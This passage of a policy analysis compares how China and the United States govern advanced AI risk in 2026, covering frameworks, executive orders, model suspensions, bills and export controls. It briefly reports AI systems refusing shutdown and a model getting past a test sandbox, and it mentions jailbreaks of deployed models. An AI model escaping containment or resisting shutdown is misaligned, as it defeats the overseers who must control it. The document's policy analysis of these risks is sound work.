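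The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The largest change is that the drafters now report escapes and shutdown refusals as actual events. They write that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. They also call for work on shared international principles for "catastrophic" AI risks.

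Framework 3.0 is guidance and creates no legal duties. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said on state television's *News 1+1*. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

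TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 are milder. They reserve "leadership" over AI applications for humans and call for ways to intervene at key stages, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Much of the advice concerns everyday problems, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Officials and state media have also used the danger to criticise the United States. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan (钟言) wrote on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. The article cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting human behaviour onto machines. It then argues that the United States, under its market-led policy, pays too little attention to safety, and presents the break-in as proof.

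One incident cannot prove that. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a test sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers in both countries evidently have trouble confining capable models.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan (青原), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In one sentence, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability), which could even threaten human survival.

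*Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. TC260 had already described a contest for control in 2024, but the committee writes for engineers and companies, whereas Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn how to think about policy. *Qiushi*'s editors cut all of the essay's proposals from a shorter version published on 27 November but kept the whole sentence.

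Those proposals are much less dramatic than the warning. Qing repeats Xi's call for human control and asks for better tools to detect risks, red lines that apply to everyone, and freedom for each country to choose how it regulates. Because rival countries distrust each other, Qing recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. The essay proposes no limit on training frontier models and no test that a developer must pass before releasing one.

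Qing also devotes very little of the essay to the danger, and discusses deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, military AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and foreign export controls at greater length. The essay is good evidence that the Party's propaganda system now accepts human extinction as a legitimate subject, but weaker evidence that the leadership plans to slow down any Chinese developer.

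### How far Beijing means it

Some Western commentators doubt that Beijing gives the risk much weight in practice. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, compared American AI executives' long essays about the dangers with what Chinese leaders write, and concluded that China notes the risks "from the top, and pragmatically ships". Cowhig (2026), in *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, calls doomsday talk a distraction and thinks Chinese leaders have been considering how AI can help build a country guided by Xi's ideology. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, says Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" that served to hold China back.

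The rules provide better evidence for this view than the commentators do. The 2023 content rules are binding, and regulators can order a provider that ignores them to suspend its service. The most detailed official guidance on loss of control is voluntary. The state supports independence with chip projects and public money. If officials' effort reflects their priorities, they put state control of content and Chinese control of the supply chain well ahead of human control over advanced models.

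The NDRC's explanation of the Opinions is consistent with this reading. When asked how to balance development and security, an NDRC official named technology ethics, data security and industrial risks as hidden dangers to study in advance. The official did not mention AI escaping human control in that answer or in the one on AI Plus.

The statements about human control may still be sincere despite these priorities. Chatbots were already producing politically awkward answers in 2023, when agents that evaded shutdown were still largely hypothetical, so regulators had an obvious reason to write content rules first. The Party also has a selfish reason to take the risk of losing control seriously, because an AI that its developers can't stop could threaten the Party's power. Xi did not have to mention loss of control to an international audience that mostly wanted to hear about cheap technology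 and training.

A government can dismiss foreign warnings about AI and still believe that AI might escape control. It may suspect, for example, that an American proposal to slow down would preserve America's lead.

"Controllable" in measure 10 most plausibly includes human control over advanced AI, but its drafters were probably thinking mainly of more familiar problems: accidents, misuse, illegal content and attacks. A binding rule requiring developers to prove, before releasing an agent, that they can stop it would be much stronger evidence of concern about losing control than another speech or essay.

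## Monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI

Measure 10 calls for systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It does not require developers to prove before release that they can stop an agent. The Opinions do not define these systems, but the Cybersecurity Law has had a chapter on "monitoring, early warning and emergency response" since 2017, so the leadership probably took a routine that officials already use against hacking and extended it to AI.

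Monitoring means collecting evidence about what AI systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Risk warning means judging that a danger is close to some limit and alerting people who can act. Emergency response means containing the harm and restoring service. For example, a laboratory might find that a new model can break into unpatched hospital computers. A regulator decides that this is serious and alerts hospitals, which disconnect the unpatched computers, patch them and restart them. Without testing, the regulator would have no finding to warn about, and the warning would be useless if nobody were required to act on it.

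The Opinions name no agency, threshold, deadline or budget for AI monitoring, risk warning or emergency response. Other documents already cover parts of this process, but most of them deal with chatbots or ordinary hacking.

| Link | Instrument | Responsible body | Legal force | In force or issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Registration and security assessment of public generative AI | Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies | Binding ministry-level rule | August 2023 |
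| Monitoring | Security standard for generative AI services | TC260 | Voluntary, but used in registration | November 2025 |
| Monitoring | AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law | National People's Congress Standing Committee | Law, addressed to the state | January 2026 |
| Monitoring | Guideline on AI measurement | Market regulator and NDRC | Guidance | May 2026 |
| Monitoring | Opinions on AI agents | Cyberspace Administration, NDRC and MIIT | Policy document | May 2026 |
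| Warning | Rules on software vulnerabilities | MIIT, Cyberspace Administration and police ministry | Binding | September 2021 |
| Warning | Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace Administration | Binding | November 2025 |
| All three | Interim measures on human-like AI services | Cyberspace Administration (lead) | Binding ministry-level rule | July 2026 |
| Warning and response | National cybersecurity emergency plan | Cyberspace Administration | Government plan | 2017 |
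| Response | National overall emergency plan | Central Committee and State Council | Joint Party-government plan | February 2025 |
| Response | Emergency guide for generative AI services | TC260 | Voluntary | 2025 |

### What the state monitors

Registration is the strictest part of the monitoring. Under the 2023 interim measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The company submits a self-assessment, an account of its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there test the model and send the file to Beijing. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and has added hundreds since.

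The assessors look mainly at a model's outputs. The 2024 version of the standard they use lists 31 risks in five groups, including banned political content, discrimination, infringement of people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields. Hacking ability is not on the list. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a very capable hacking model and use it internally for months without registering it.

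Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, the state will strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision for AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that the law's AI provisions give a solid legal basis for making the technology trustworthy, reliable and controllable. The provisions support the regulators' authority, but the law's AI article assigns this work to the state and does not require developers to run tests or file reports.

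China also has competent testing institutes. MIIT's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology runs safety benchmarks, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tests models for dangerous abilities. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. None of the three appears to have a legal right to examine a frontier model before release.

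Their results also need to be comparable. Suppose one laboratory gives a model an hour for each hacking task and finds that it solves 20%, while another allows a day and finds that it solves 60%. A regulator with a 50% limit would reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The measurement guideline from the market regulator and the NDRC could help. According to CGTN, its six areas include core technology, technical standards and a measurement service industry. The market regulator presents it mainly as a way to improve the quality of the AI sector, so performance tests may take attention away from safety tests.

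The May 2026 opinions sort decisions involving agents into three tiers: those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. A travel-booking agent might compare trains by itself but need permission to pay. According to China Policy, the agencies are also exploring a registration platform for agents and support mandatory standards for the use of agents in health care, transport, the media and public security. The platform is only an idea in a policy document so far, but if it goes ahead, it could help investigators find out who runs a misbehaving agent.

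### Who raises the alarm

For ordinary hacking, the warning system is quite precise. The 2017 emergency plan has four alert levels, from blue to red. The reporting measures of November 2025 give most network operators four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour, to report a "relatively major" incident. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan.

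These thresholds measure damage already done, so a test showing that a model could shut down a power station triggers no duty to report. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework comes closer to what an AI warning system needs. It would grade risks by a system's intelligence as well as by where and how widely people use it, but it does not tie a grade to a deadline or an agency.

The 2021 vulnerability rules fill part of this gap. Makers of network products must tell MIIT about a security flaw in their product within two days of learning of it. This rule fairly clearly applies if a bug in a model's safety filter lets strangers read users' conversations. It is much less clear that it applies to a model that works as designed and is good at hacking.

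Setting a limit for dangerous abilities would be difficult even with a clear legal duty. An agency might receive 10,000 reports about AI a month, ten of which point to real danger. If its screening caught nine of the ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, or about 100 reports, only about one alert in twelve would be real. Officials would have to check every alert, and if they passed them all on to hospitals and power companies, people there would soon stop reading them.

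Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, appears to think the existing measures are not enough. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September he called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His ministry would presumably want a part in it, which adds another agency to those that could take charge.

### Who contains the harm

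The February 2025 emergency plan is a joint document with the same status as the Opinions. It covers emergencies ranging from earthquakes to epidemics and mentions AI security alongside network and data security, but has no procedure for an AI incident. If one occurred, the Cyberspace Administration would probably use its 2017 plan, with technical help from the national computer emergency team, CNCERT.

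The 2023 measures require a company that runs a public AI service to stop generating any illegal output it finds, remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn the user, or restrict or cut off the account, and keep records. TC260's 2025 emergency guide gives providers more detailed advice on preparing for and handling incidents. TC260's May 2026 ethics guidelines also mention emergency response, but the World Internet Conference describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

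The Cybersecurity Law also allows the state, with the State Council's approval, to temporarily limit network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency. This could slow an AI-driven attack, but it would also cut off hospitals, shops and the engineers trying to help.

The most complete chain from monitoring to emergency response covers emotional harm. Science and Technology Daily reports that interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 required providers to watch for signs of dependence or distress. If a user spoke clearly of suicide, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. No Chinese rule appears to be as specific about a model that helps people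 to hack.

### An open-weight model that helps attackers

Suppose a Chinese company releases a new open-weight model and also offers it as a chatbot in China. A month later, a security firm finds that the model can write working attacks on a common hospital records system.

Before release, the company has to register the chatbot and have it assessed, but the assessors concentrate on content and may never test its hacking ability. If the company had published only the weights, it could argue that it provided no service to the public and so didn't need to register.

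**Discovery.** The maker of the hospital software must report the flaw to MIIT within two days of learning about it. No rule clearly requires anyone to report that the model can exploit it. The security firm may tell the AI company, the government or nobody, though the 2021 rules restrict what it can publish about the flaw.

In the first attack, criminals use a downloaded copy of the model to shut down several hospitals. The hospitals must report within four hours if the damage is large enough, or within one hour if the state classes their systems as critical infrastructure. Their reports describe the attack but may not mention the model, because stolen data and locked computers seldom reveal which AI wrote the code.

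**Containment.** Officials can order the company to fix or suspend its chatbot, and can tell Chinese download sites to remove the model's weights. Other Chinese companies that have built public services on the model must also act against illegal use. Police can pursue the attackers, and hospitals can repair their software. China cannot give orders to Hugging Face, the American site where most foreign users would get the weights.

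The duties largely do not cover copies that people have already downloaded. A person who keeps a private copy does not have to delete it. The company has no technical means to recall these copies and may not know who has them.

If people download the model 1,000 times an hour, they will have downloaded it about 720,000 times after 30 days. Cutting the takedown time from 24 hours to four would prevent a further 20,000 downloads, less than 3% of that total. Finding the danger before release would have prevented all of them. Better monitoring can therefore do much more than a better emergency response for open-weight models. Hospitals also gain more from a quick repair than from a quick takedown, because the repair protects them against every copy of the model.

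Real download counts can be much higher. ifeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that put Chinese open models at 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 600 million times and built over 170,000 variants from them. Many of these downloads must be repeats, but a safety notice from Alibaba would still not reach many of the variants.

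The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion on AI liability may also give open-source developers some protection. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute of AI law at Tsinghua University, said on state television's *News 1+1* that they can be exempt because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. Such an exemption encourages sharing but weakens the financial reason to test before release. Because the court bases liability on fault, it is unclear whether a developer who knew about the hacking ability could use the exemption.

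Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, has proposed a partial remedy. Its draft AI regulation has a chapter on open source and would set up graded safety assessments for open-source technology, according to 每日商报. The public could comment until 27 August 2026. The newspaper doesn't report who would do the grading or whether a bad grade would stop a release. The draft would also shield some providers of open-source data from liability. A Hangzhou regulation would not bind Moonshot, which is in Beijing. But Outlook, a magazine that Xinhua publishes, describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward national safety rules.

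### The NDRC's statement of 3 November

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said China would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. In the same answer, which 每日经济新闻 printed at length, he promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, and laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

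A life-cycle standard would apply from data collection through training, release and later updates to retirement. If a chatbot passes its assessment in January and the developer enables it to operate a computer in March, a single test before launch provides very little information about the March version. Standards for training could also cover models that a company uses only internally, if the drafters choose to include them.

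Wang spoke at least as much about making regulation easier for companies, which are to get transition periods, clearer requirements and advice on compliance. The NDRC will support "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under supervision and with more tolerance for mistakes. Each sandbox is to have rules for entry, testing, use and exit, and plans to limit the damage if something goes wrong. For instance, a hospital might let an AI system suggest treatments to 20 doctors, who can overrule it, before anyone offers it more widely.

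His most relevant promise on risk warning was that the government would "push" developers and operators to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. He set no deadline or penalty. In the domestic part of his answer, he used the phrase "monitoring and warning" only about jobs that AI might replace.

Wang was more specific about working with other countries. He said this year's AI security incidents had shown that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and called for cooperation on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and response, according to 新浪财经. Such cooperation would help in the hospital case, where the download site and many of the copies are abroad. Xi and the American president had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, ifeng reports.

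The law has not been written and the standards have no announced date. It is therefore premature to regard Wang's plan as one of the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks, as the same ifeng article says people do.

### Waiting for an AI law

Caixin pointed out the day after Wang spoke that China had no dedicated national AI law. The government has published no official draft. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed an AI bill, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer commitment to work on AI legislation.

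The language grew stronger again during 2026:

- In March the legislature's work report promised only to strengthen research on AI legislation, according to 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language Global Times. The justice minister, He Rong, said that this research would speed up.
- On 11 May the State Council published a plan to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, told the relevant bodies to get on with research and drafting, and left the date of any review open.
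- On 31 July an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that work on the AI Law would go faster, as IT之家 reported.
- On 3 November Wang called the future legislation "foundational" as well as comprehensive.

The legislature usually reads a bill three times, and its Standing Committee normally meets every two months. Even if a draft arrived early in 2027, adoption before mid-year would be unusually fast.

Scholars have written drafts of their own. In October four institutes at Zhejiang University published version 1.0 of an expert proposal. Scholars told Caixin that it protects users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The proposal has no official standing, though officials may borrow from it.

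In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi defended China's habit of regulating one field at a time and writing a general law later. AI in a car and AI in a hospital cause different problems, and a law that tries to cover everything can end up as a list of vague principles. He thinks legislators should wait until they understand the technology, its uses and how current regulation has worked. But he also wants the rules on registration, transparency and safety assessment raised from ministry level to a higher legal rank. Ministries can impose only mild penalties on their own authority, while a law could let a regulator demand tests of a frontier model and heavily fine a developer who refused.

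His approach suits risks that grow slowly, but it is riskier for abilities that improve within months from one model to the next. Experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily called this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easy to control at first, but controlling it has become difficult by the time people know what harm it does.

### Fewer inspections, more data

Measure 15 affects how agencies would run the three systems. In the measure's section on market regulation, the leadership calls for joint supervision by several departments, fewer on-site inspections, and a model in which officials "decide with data and manage with data". These provisions apply to all markets, but they come right after the sentence on strengthening governance of AI and biology.

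Joint supervision would reduce duplicate inspections, since the Cyberspace Administration, MIIT, the police, the market regulator and the NDRC all regulate parts of AI. If each inspected a robot maker four times a year, the company would have 20 visits, which joint inspections could cut to four. Wang's promise that agencies would recognise one another's findings is also meant to avoid repeated checks. But these changes may benefit companies more than the public unless someone is responsible for risks that no agency covers.

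Operating data could help inspectors choose their visits better. If 50 out of 1,000 companies have a serious safety problem, inspectors who make 100 random visits will find about five of them. If the data help them pick companies with a 30% chance of a problem, they will find about 15 in 50 visits, three times as many with half the inspections.

This works for machines that produce reliable records, such as the braking data of a driverless car, but less well for a frontier model. A log of users' past requests doesn't show what the model could do for a skilled attacker, and the company controls the log. Inspectors would need to run their own tests on the model. They could do this remotely, but the Opinions don't give them the right to.

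According to Yicai, the NDRC explained that officials should balance vitality with order, be tolerant and prudent, start with pilots, and treat different fields differently. Yicai's account includes no example for AI. Treating fields differently could justify light supervision of a translation app but strict testing of a model that can find flaws in power-station software.

### What safety tests have found

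Chinese developers test their models for safety, but they have published fairly little about the most dangerous abilities. Seventeen of them signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 that included having safety teams and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Zhipu had also signed international commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

DeepSeek gave one of the more detailed accounts in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that adding an external risk-control system made its service much safer. That system does not come with the weights, so officials who test DeepSeek's own chatbot may see safer behavior than people get from a downloaded copy of R1.

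The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was more critical that month. It found that R1-0528, a later version of R1, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre has an obvious interest in this result, because its government wants foreign customers to choose American models, but anyone can download R1 and repeat the test.

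In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, proposed a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. These lines closely resemble the thresholds missing from measure 10. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The cyberattack result is out of date because models have since become much better at hacking.

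Kimi K3 got past its sandbox in a British test, not a Chinese one. Chinese institutes may find similar behaviour without publishing it, so the public record probably understates what Chinese officials know. Outsiders also cannot use that record to check whether anyone acted on such findings.

### Paper systems and how they grow

Sceptics can fairly object that the three systems are still mostly plans. Eighteen months after Xi called for them, they still had no lead agency, and in the Beijing News interview the NDRC official described them as something to build. No binding rule clearly requires anyone to report a model's dangerous abilities.

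The usual reply is that Chinese rules often start as vague texts like this one, and there is a good deal of evidence for it. The 2023 measures required providers to label AI-generated images and video, and since September 2025 detailed rules have required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The safety standard for chatbots went from a committee document to a national standard in under two years. The measures on human-like services took effect less than seven months after the draft. Authorities also enforce some of these duties. Procuratorate Daily reports that in 2025 police punished a training data services company for processing facial data without the required assessment.

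But in all of these cases, officials could see the harm and knew whom to regulate. Fake videos were already spreading, and somebody was running the service. A model's ability to hack is harder to see, and the developer may no longer control copies of the model. A place in an official plan also does not guarantee action. The State Council has included the AI bill in its plans, dropped it and then restored it.

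Some of the gaps can be filled without a new law. The Cyberspace Administration wrote both the 2025 measures on incident reporting and the guide that grades incidents, so it could add a grade for dangerous abilities found in testing and specify who must report them. China's first mandatory standard for autonomous driving systems, which Science and Technology Daily also lists among recent measures, shows that regulators will set compulsory technical requirements for AI when a failure could kill people on the road.

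## Chinese and US government approaches to advanced AI risk

The United States has no national AI law either. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that Trump administration officials spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security while trying to override state laws on AI safety. They changed course after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. By the end of June, they had made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third.

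### The June order

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

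Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Officials and the developer then choose "trusted partners" to receive it next, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The 30-day limit covers only the period before these partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than a month.

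Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence. The rest of the order is mostly about computer security. Agencies and companies are to form a clearinghouse that searches for software flaws, confirms them and decides which patches to send out first. The clearinghouse resembles the monitoring, warning and response in measure 10 of the Opinions, but it covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that evades its developer's controls, would be a covered model only if it was also good at hacking.

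### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls of its kind.

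The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders have no detailed government account to compare with Anthropic's. The company also said that American officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, a developer can cooperate with testing before release and still be ordered to suspend access to its model afterwards.

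The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic promised to give the government more access to models before release, according to GovConWire. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers on 26 June. It got permission for a broad launch in July.

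### The dispute over de facto licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, gives the full argument. No single step is a licence, but together the steps let the president's officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

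The main argument against the label is legal. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. This may overstate how readily courts would block export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of government agencies, which leaves companies mainly with constitutional claims. A company that sued would also lose customers while it waited for a ruling.

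"De facto licensing" therefore describes the events of June and July fairly well, though two companies are a small sample. But applicants for a normal licence know what standard they have to meet. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and has refused to publish it. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, or whether a company that joins may still share a model with a foreign government. Anthropic and OpenAI want a codified process instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

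Critics on the left and right fear that officials will abuse control over AI models for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that whoever holds office will use any choke point as a political tool. Conner imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. The institute would rely on voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since 2024. Conner wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Voluntary testing needs no new law, but it doesn't let officials force a developer to fix a dangerous model. The events of June suggest that officials who lack a suitable power will use one meant for another purpose.

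On 29 September the US administration announced another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents.

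Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that each company agreed in December to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline.

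### Congress and the states

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three serious proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
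| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding safety rules | No federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, including for internal use |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI require minimum levels of human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, or until December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027.

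None of the three is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer, Maloy, while the other two have no Republican backers. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings and votes more likely, but Trump could still veto a bill.

Until Congress acts, states provide most of the binding American rules on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. New York's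 RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks of this kind.

Washington had tried to override such laws. An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Bullock considered it the best federal safety framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. As introduced in July, it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to Policy Gradients. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

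### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, a week after the Opinions came out, the Chinese government proposed export controls of its own. The draft, from the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The ban would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, and AI agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

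The restricted list would include models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and models with certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not access through a programming interface. Foreign customers could therefore still use a restricted model over the internet. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft was published.

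The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but they seem better suited to protecting Chinese technology. Asking whether a model leads the world helps officials judge how much China might lose by exporting it, but not how much harm it could do. Any hacker with an account might also still be able to use a restricted model. The ministry describes the revision as routine and aimed at no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

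A developer could avoid the size limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, and American proposals based on computing power have the same weakness. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any such threshold, and even a classified capability test, should only be a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous abilities, checks for changes made after training, and incident reports.

The controls could still matter for safety in one way. AsiaOne reports that they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. If the final rules treat posting new weights on a foreign website as an export, Chinese officials would for the first time have a regular chance to examine a large open-weight model before anyone can download it. The draft does not appear to require safety tests, so officials would have to choose to run them.

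### The two systems compared

| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks do officials name? | Illegal content, accidents, attacks and loss of human control, across several documents; the Opinions give only the general formula | Hacking, in the June order; mass casualties and very large damage, in state laws |
| Who must act? | Providers of public AI services | Large developers under state law; others only if they volunteer or receive an order |
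| Does anyone check a model before release? | Yes, for public chatbots that could influence opinion, but mainly for content | Voluntary in law, hard to refuse in practice |
| How can the state stop a model? | Refuse registration or suspend the service; under the draft, refuse an export licence | Export controls and informal pressure |
| What about open-weight models? | Registration only if someone offers them as a public service; possibly export licences | Outside the federal framework |
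| What can the public see? | Rules, standards and lists of registered services, but few test results | Companies' safety frameworks and reports, but not the federal framework |

The last row goes against the usual picture of the two governments. China published its draft export list, so foreign companies can see the proposed limits, while the US administration will not publish the framework it uses to review the most powerful American models. But American companies, courts and newspapers can openly challenge a government decision, as Anthropic did within hours, whereas a Chinese developer would take a much larger risk by doing so.

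Neither government has a good way to handle open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework doesn't cover open models and was never designed to reach developers in rival countries. American export rules also generally exempt published software. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at certain choke points.

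### A dangerous ability found ten days before release

Suppose that, ten days before the planned release of a closed model, the developer's testers find that the model can take over the pumps at a common type of water plant.

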